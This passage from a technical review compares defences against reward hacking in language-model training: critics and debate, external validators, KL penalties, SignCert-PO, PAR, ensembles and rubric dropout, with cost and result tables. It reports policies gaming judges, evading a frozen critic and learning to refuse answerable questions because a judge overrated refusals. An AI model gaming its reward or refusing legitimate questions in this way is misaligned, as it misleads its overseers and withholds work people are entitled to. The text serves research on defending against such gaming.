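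An example shows how accuracy can rise under such a judge. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and without a critic the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, so 80% of its verdicts are correct. If harsh criticism lowers both acceptance rates by 50 percentage points, only 50% of the verdicts are correct. But a right solution still gets 0.3 more reward than a wrong one on average, so training favours right solutions. The correlation that Kenton and colleagues use would fall only from 0.33 to 0.25. Part of the contrast between the two studies may therefore come from how they measure the judge.

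The set-ups also differ. Kenton and colleagues note that the policy used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions correctly, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to hold it back. Kenton and colleagues' policy still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. The strict word limit on critiques may matter at least as much. Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's behaviour to its incentive to attack every solution and to having the last word, but the critic in the two-turn runs at Google DeepMind had both as well. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

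### Whether the critic needs training

A prompted critic with frozen weights would be simpler and could not learn to game the judge. In early experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics gave results similar to or worse than the judge alone.

The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different conclusion in 2026 without training any model. For each of 28 coding, logic and formal-proof questions, they sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. This let them apply best-of-N selection to the solver and the critic separately. On coding problems, when the judge had no critic to help it, stronger selection of solutions raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most persuasive critiques brought no further measurable gain.

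A policy trained on thousands of problems can learn what a fixed critic always misses, and best-of-N can't reproduce this important part of training. The sample was also too small to reveal a modest benefit. On the formal proofs, giving the solver more reasoning tokens helped more than debate did.

A critic also has to know more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems, again without training. In three pairs, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs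 are too few to establish a rule, but developers can easily test before training whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks its objections.

Even a critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones may struggle to convince a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key in two ways. It easily learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict.

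### Letting an outside check settle the objection

If a program or a database can test the critic's claim, the critic doesn't have to persuade anyone. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy and a critic using such tests.

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
2. For each answer, the critic names one requirement that the answer probably fails, such as a doubtful fact in a biography or an input that might break a program.
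3. An external validator checks only that requirement.
4. If the failure is real, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise the policy earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. The policy trains on pairs of answers that passed and failed. The critic trains on pairs of confirmed and unconfirmed objections.

An answer that must meet every requirement is only as good as its worst result on any of them. The critic searches for that worst result, so the validator does not have to test everything. This search becomes more valuable as the policy improves, because random checks find fewer errors. In eight-sentence biographies by the model Qwen3-8B, about 35% of the stated facts were wrong before training and 11% afterwards, so a randomly chosen check would find an error about a third as often.

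| Training of Qwen3-8B | Facts that were correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | none |
| Against a fixed reward model | 72.3% | none |
| Checking every fact | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Checking the critic's choice | 88.9% | 76,800 |

On code, the critic's advantage over ordinary testing was small. A 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 50.8% on a set of benchmarks rose to 53.2% when trained with the critic and 52.3% when trained with a fixed set of tests, but fell to 49.1% when trained with a reward model. However, training with the critic used 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million.

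Wu and colleagues also froze the critic, and the policy learned to avoid its usual criticisms. On code, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a trained critic stayed above 39%. On biographies by a smaller model, the share of correct facts was slightly higher with the frozen critic (82.5%) than with the trained one (81.7%), but only because the policy wrote less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts with the frozen critic, 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training.

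The validator limits what this method can achieve. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training. The biography test used FactScore both to check facts during training and to measure the final result, so it can't show whether the policy learned to exploit FactScore's errors.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

The strongest evidence for critics comes from maths, code and facts that a tool can look up. Nobody appears to have shown that debate training reduces gaming on essays, advice or open-ended research.

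Debates about factual claims, without any training, give some reason to doubt that a critic helps a language-model judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Most language-model judges showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a decline that could be due to chance. The results may not carry over directly to debate training, because these debaters had to defend assigned positions, whereas a solver in debate training chooses its own answer.

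Another approach replaces the judge with examples of expert answers. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), one model acts as both policy and critic. The critic compares an expert's answer with the policy's and earns a reward for identifying the expert's, while the policy earns a reward for fooling the critic. On poetry writing, the method improved a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 19.1% over the alternatives. Developers need expert answers to use it, and the critic may learn to distinguish them by style instead of quality.

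To test debate on open-ended tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful judge that is not used in training. That judge could miss gaming, as the gold judge did when it rewarded invented refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A convincing test would also have subject experts read the answers without the critiques, and would compare policies trained with and without a critic at the same learning rate.

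## What the defences cost and how they combine

Some defences multiply the number of verdicts a judge must give, while others need only a small change to the training code. The training runs by Lyu and colleagues provide a common baseline for comparing them. Each run had 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, so scoring every answer once takes 300 × 32 × 8 = 76,800 verdicts.

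### Verdicts, tokens and prices

| Scoring method | Verdicts | Reasoning tokens, at 982 per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one score per answer | 76,800 | 75 million |
| One judge, one comparison per pair of answers | 268,800 | 264 million |
| Five judges, one score each per answer | 384,000 | 377 million |
| One judge, eight votes per answer | 614,400 | 603 million |

A group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, so judging every pair requires 28 verdicts, while scoring each answer separately requires eight. Showing the judge each pair in both orders doubles the 28 verdicts to 56. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with separate scores on the same hardware.

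Eight votes from one judge, as in the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, take more compute than single scores from five judges, but they average out only that judge's randomness, not its biases.

The last column uses the average reasoning length of the most thorough judge in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Their judge that reasoned for only 43 tokens would need 3.3 million tokens to score every answer once. Running the reasoning judges took 32 GPUs, as many as training the policy. The 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3,800 GPU-hours.

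Prices vary even more than token counts. Yang and colleagues list their training judge, GPT-4o-mini, at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and their gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $3 and $15. If a verdict requires reading 2,000 tokens and writing 300, the common budget costs about $37 with the training judge and $806 with the gold judge.

Using the gold judge only for monitoring can also be expensive. Scoring 1,000 test answers every 20 steps adds 15,000 verdicts, or about $158, which is more than four times the cost of the training verdicts. With 100 test answers, monitoring costs about $16, but the gold score is noisier.

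### Defences that need no extra verdicts

A KL penalty requires running the reference model on every answer, but no extra judging. Rubric dropout changes only how existing verdicts become a reward. Gradient regularisation adds a second gradient calculation, which takes a small part of each step's time. In Ackermann and colleagues' measurements on maths problems, generating answers took 7.4 seconds per step, while the method increased the policy update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

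Simple rules can also limit a judge's mistakes. The library described in *AgentTune* (2026) caps the judge's score at 0.2 if an answer shares no vocabulary with the documents the agent retrieved. This keeps unrelated answers from scoring well, although a policy could get round the rule by copying a few words from the documents.

The cheapest defence for best-of-N is to reduce N, which saves money. Going from 16 to 4 cuts the number of answers and verdicts by three-quarters, and in the simple example it also improves the selected answers. But selection has to be repeated for every prompt, so best-of-16 needs 76,800 verdicts for 4,800 prompts, as many as the whole training run. HedgeTune, the method from Khalaf and colleagues for choosing N or the strength of soft selection, adds little to the cost, but developers first need gold scores for a set of answers.

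A defence that seems to need no extra judge verdicts can need many once it is tuned. Ono and colleagues tried six KL weights for their smaller policies. Six runs of the common size would need 460,800 verdicts, which is more than a single run with five judges would need. Developers also need some gold scores to decide which setting worked best.

### Costs in quality

A KL penalty slows useful changes along with harmful ones, and it lowered accuracy in one setting tested by Ackermann and colleagues and in one setting in *Wrong the Same Way*. Debate also slows learning. Kenton and colleagues trained their solver with a quarter of the usual learning rate and half of each batch. If progress were proportional to both, the solver would need eight times as many steps. The real slowdown is probably smaller, since progress is rarely proportional to the learning rate.

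Chi-squared penalties and the cautious selection rule tested by Yu and colleagues can sacrifice good answers that look unusual.

Strict judging can teach a policy to refuse questions it could answer, as the five-judge vote did with former capitals. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the policies refused because the judge overrated their refusals. A more lenient threshold could help in the first case but not in the second, so developers who notice more refusals should find out which mistake the judge is making.

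Rubric dropout did little visible harm at moderate levels. In the medical runs with the largest policy, the average training reward on the full rubric was 97.6% with half the criteria dropped and 98.0% without dropout. This reward is weak evidence of quality because it comes from the judge that the policy was gaming, but the similar scores show that dropout was not simply slowing training down. Dropout also kept the policy's science answers more varied late in training.

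### Testing how fragile an advantage is

Ono and colleagues compared five ways of training against the same kind of reward model. Their own method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to answers for which a small error in the reward model could reverse the sign of the advantage. That sign decides whether training makes an answer more or less likely.

Like HARVE, the method assumes a reward model that computes its score as h · F, from the answer's representation F and the weights h. It uses a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so an answer's advantage is

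A = h · (F − F̄)

where F̄ is the average of F over the group. If the weights change by a vector of length d, the advantage can change by at most d times the length of F − F̄. The smallest change that could reverse the sign is therefore

radius = |A| / (length of F − F̄)

Training then proceeds as follows.

1. Calculate the radius of every answer in the batch.
2. Choose a threshold ε so that a fixed share of the answers have a smaller radius. The researchers tried shares from 10% to 50%.
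3. Multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/radius and update the policy.

Suppose the reward model scores two answers equally, giving both an advantage of +0.4, but the first is 0.5 from the group's average and the second is 2 from it. Their radii are 0.8 and 0.2. With ε = 0.3, their new advantages are +0.25 and −0.2, so training now discourages the second answer.

The researchers compared this with three other defences. The ensemble used the mean score of three smaller reward models minus a penalty for disagreement. BSPO keeps the policy close to the range of answers that the starting model could give. AdvPO lowers rewards that look uncertain, using the reward model's training data to help estimate the uncertainty. The table gives each policy's win rate against reference answers, according to the gold judge.

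| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| No added defence | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
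| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings and added almost no time per step. BSPO made each step 25% to 32% slower and AdvPO 45% to 53% slower in the two settings where the researchers timed them.

The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on all four summary tasks. Its reward models were smaller than the single one, to keep the total size similar, but an ensemble of three full-size models did no better with the smallest policy (5.9%). In contrast, the ensembles tested by Coste and colleagues succeeded. Shared pretraining alone can't explain the difference, because the members of those ensembles shared it too.

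Much of SignCert-PO's advantage disappears with early stopping. In the first column, the best checkpoint from ordinary training reached 55.8%, only about four points below SignCert-PO's final result. The advantage also shrank as the reward model's training data increased. The researchers chose each method's settings by gold score on the evaluation prompts, which developers without a gold judge can't do. For the larger policies, they tuned SignCert-PO's threshold but not the KL weight of ordinary training, so the comparison may favour SignCert-PO.

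An exploit can also escape detection if it has a large lead while its representation stays close to the group's average, because its radius is then large and it keeps most of its advantage. Gradient regularisation targets such cases, so the two methods may catch different exploits, but neither study tested them together.

### Other direct comparisons

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared eight defences in PPO training of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their own, called PAR, turns the reward model's score into a value between 0 and 1:

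reward = σ( score of answer − score of a reference answer )

A lead of 2 points over the reference answer gives a reward of 0.88 and a lead of 6 gives 0.998, so extreme scores add little reward.

After one pass through the training data, the policy trained without a defence had a length-corrected win rate of 0.1% against the starting model. PAR reached 70.8%, rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 reached 67.0%, and averaging the weights of several reward models reached 60.7%. Four other defences ended at or near zero. One of them, ODIN, separates length from quality in the reward model, yet its policy's answers were four times as long as the starting model's. These figures all come from the end of the first pass, so they do not show how well early stopping would have worked.

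PAR made less difference with GRPO. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR mainly helps by stabilising the second network that PPO uses to estimate expected scores, and GRPO has no such network. GRPO's standardisation also limits PAR's effect, because an exploit that outscores seven equally scored answers gets the same advantage however large its lead is. PAR has no effect on best-of-N because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

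Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets and gradient regularisation on the general instruction task where they combined a KL penalty with early stopping. With the KL penalty, their 3-billion-parameter policy won 52.8% of comparisons, against 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. They repeated the comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with several reward models. Gradient regularisation helped most with the weaker reward models, and resets did slightly better with the strongest.

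*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares defences in a setting where the policy can exploit a loophole in a test environment instead of a judge. All of them kept use of the loophole below 20%, but only two also preserved the policy's ability to do the task properly: penalising detected gaming, and removing gaming examples from the data used to fine-tune the policy before reinforcement learning. Both require knowing which answers exploit the loophole, but filtering the data requires this only once, before training begins.

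### Which defences complement each other

Limiting how far the policy moves and improving the judge's scores address different weaknesses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) makes this distinction explicit by separating the KL weight from a second coefficient, written here as τ, that controls caution about uncertain scores:

cautious score = −τ · log( average of exp(−score/τ) )

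For an ensemble, the average is over the judges. If two judges score the exploit 1.0 and 0.2, the cautious score is 0.33 at τ = 0.2. It approaches the minimum, 0.2, as τ falls and the mean, 0.6, as τ rises. Developers can therefore penalise disagreement between judges heavily without also holding the policy close to the reference model, although the paper sets both coefficients to the same value for simplicity.

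Several experiments support combining a KL penalty with another defence. Coste and colleagues needed only a small KL penalty once they used an ensemble, and Tamber and colleagues' hardened reward models helped at both KL weights tested. SignCert-PO failed when the KL penalty was very small.

With best-of-N, reducing the exploit's lead is not enough. The ensemble has to change the ranking, or developers have to lower N.

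Defences that limit the same thing overlap more. A KL penalty, early stopping and a smaller N all limit how strongly the judge's score can change the answers. Using two of them may still be worthwhile, since a penalty improved results even with early stopping in experiments by Ackermann and colleagues. However, none of them changes how the judge ranks answers.

Ono and colleagues tested two defences separately and together. With their smallest policy, retraining the reward model as the policy changed raised the win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%. SignCert-PO alone reached 60.0%, and the two together reached 62.3%. Either method alone therefore achieved most of the combined gain, although the results with retraining come from single runs.

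A critic could complement ensembles, rotated prompts and disagreement-based hardening, because it might expose a mistake that every judge or prompt misses. Rubric dropout may also work well with a better judge. Dropout reduces the gain from satisfying a single criterion with little effort, and a better judge is less likely to accept vague statements as meeting that criterion. Neither combination appears to have a published test.

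### Costs and evidence compared

| Defence | Error it addresses | Error it leaves | Added cost | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Gaming late in training | Mistakes that the gold judge shares | Gold scores during training | Ono and colleagues: 55.8% win rate at the best checkpoint, 21.0% at the end |
| KL penalty | Large moves towards overrated answers | Exploits that need little KL divergence | Reference model, tuning | Ackermann and colleagues: 55.5% accuracy, 1.9% without |
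| Gradient regularisation | Exploits on narrow peaks | Broad regions of overrated answers | About 1% more time per step in one test | Ackermann and colleagues: 67.8% accuracy, 1.9% without |
| SignCert-PO | Advantages that a small judge error could reverse | Exploits with a large, stable lead | Almost none, but needs the judge's internal values | Ono and colleagues: 60.0% win rate, 21.0% without |
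| PAR | Extreme scores | Wrong rankings | A score for a reference answer | Fu and colleagues: 70.8% win rate, 0.1% without |
| Cautious best-of-N | Rare or unfamiliar exploits | Common, ordinary-looking mistakes | Less with a lower N, otherwise tuning | Yu and colleagues: 81.1% accuracy at N = 512, 71.5% without |
| Ensemble | Mistakes specific to one judge | Shared mistakes | Five times the verdicts with five judges | Coste and colleagues: no gaming with a small KL penalty |
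| Rubric dropout | Cheap ways to meet single criteria | Flaws in the judge itself | No extra verdicts | Yang and colleagues: 57.4% late gold score in science, 50.4% without |
| Rotated judge prompts | Tricks tied to one wording | Tricks that work under every wording | No extra verdicts | No controlled test |
| Hardened judge | Exploits found before training | New exploits | Search and retraining | Bukharin and colleagues: policies stayed above their starting level for two to three times as many steps |
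| Retrained judge | Mistakes on the policy's new answers | Mistakes in the labels | Repeated judge training, often new labels | Ono and colleagues: 57.6% win rate, 21.0% without |
| Judge with long reasoning | Errors of hasty scoring | Exploits that also fool stronger judges | About 980 tokens per verdict | Liu and colleagues: rising gold scores, but many useless answers |
| Critic | Mistakes the judge can confirm once it sees them | False but persuasive objections | Critiques, slower training | Kenton and colleagues: 74.7% peak accuracy, 72.6% without |

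The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the defences, because the size of an improvement depends on the baseline. SignCert-PO gained 39 points over the final checkpoint of ordinary training but only four over the best checkpoint. A defence also looks better when training without it collapses completely, as in the comparison by Fu and colleagues.

Win rates also depend on the gold judge. The same policies trained with SignCert-PO had a win rate of 43.7% with Gemma 3 as the judge, 60.0% with the main gold judge and 78.5% with GPT-4.1 Nano. Even similar studies may not be comparable. Ackermann et al. and Ono et al. both tested 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policies on AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, but before reinforcement learning the policies won 26.3% of comparisons in one study and 47.9% in the other.
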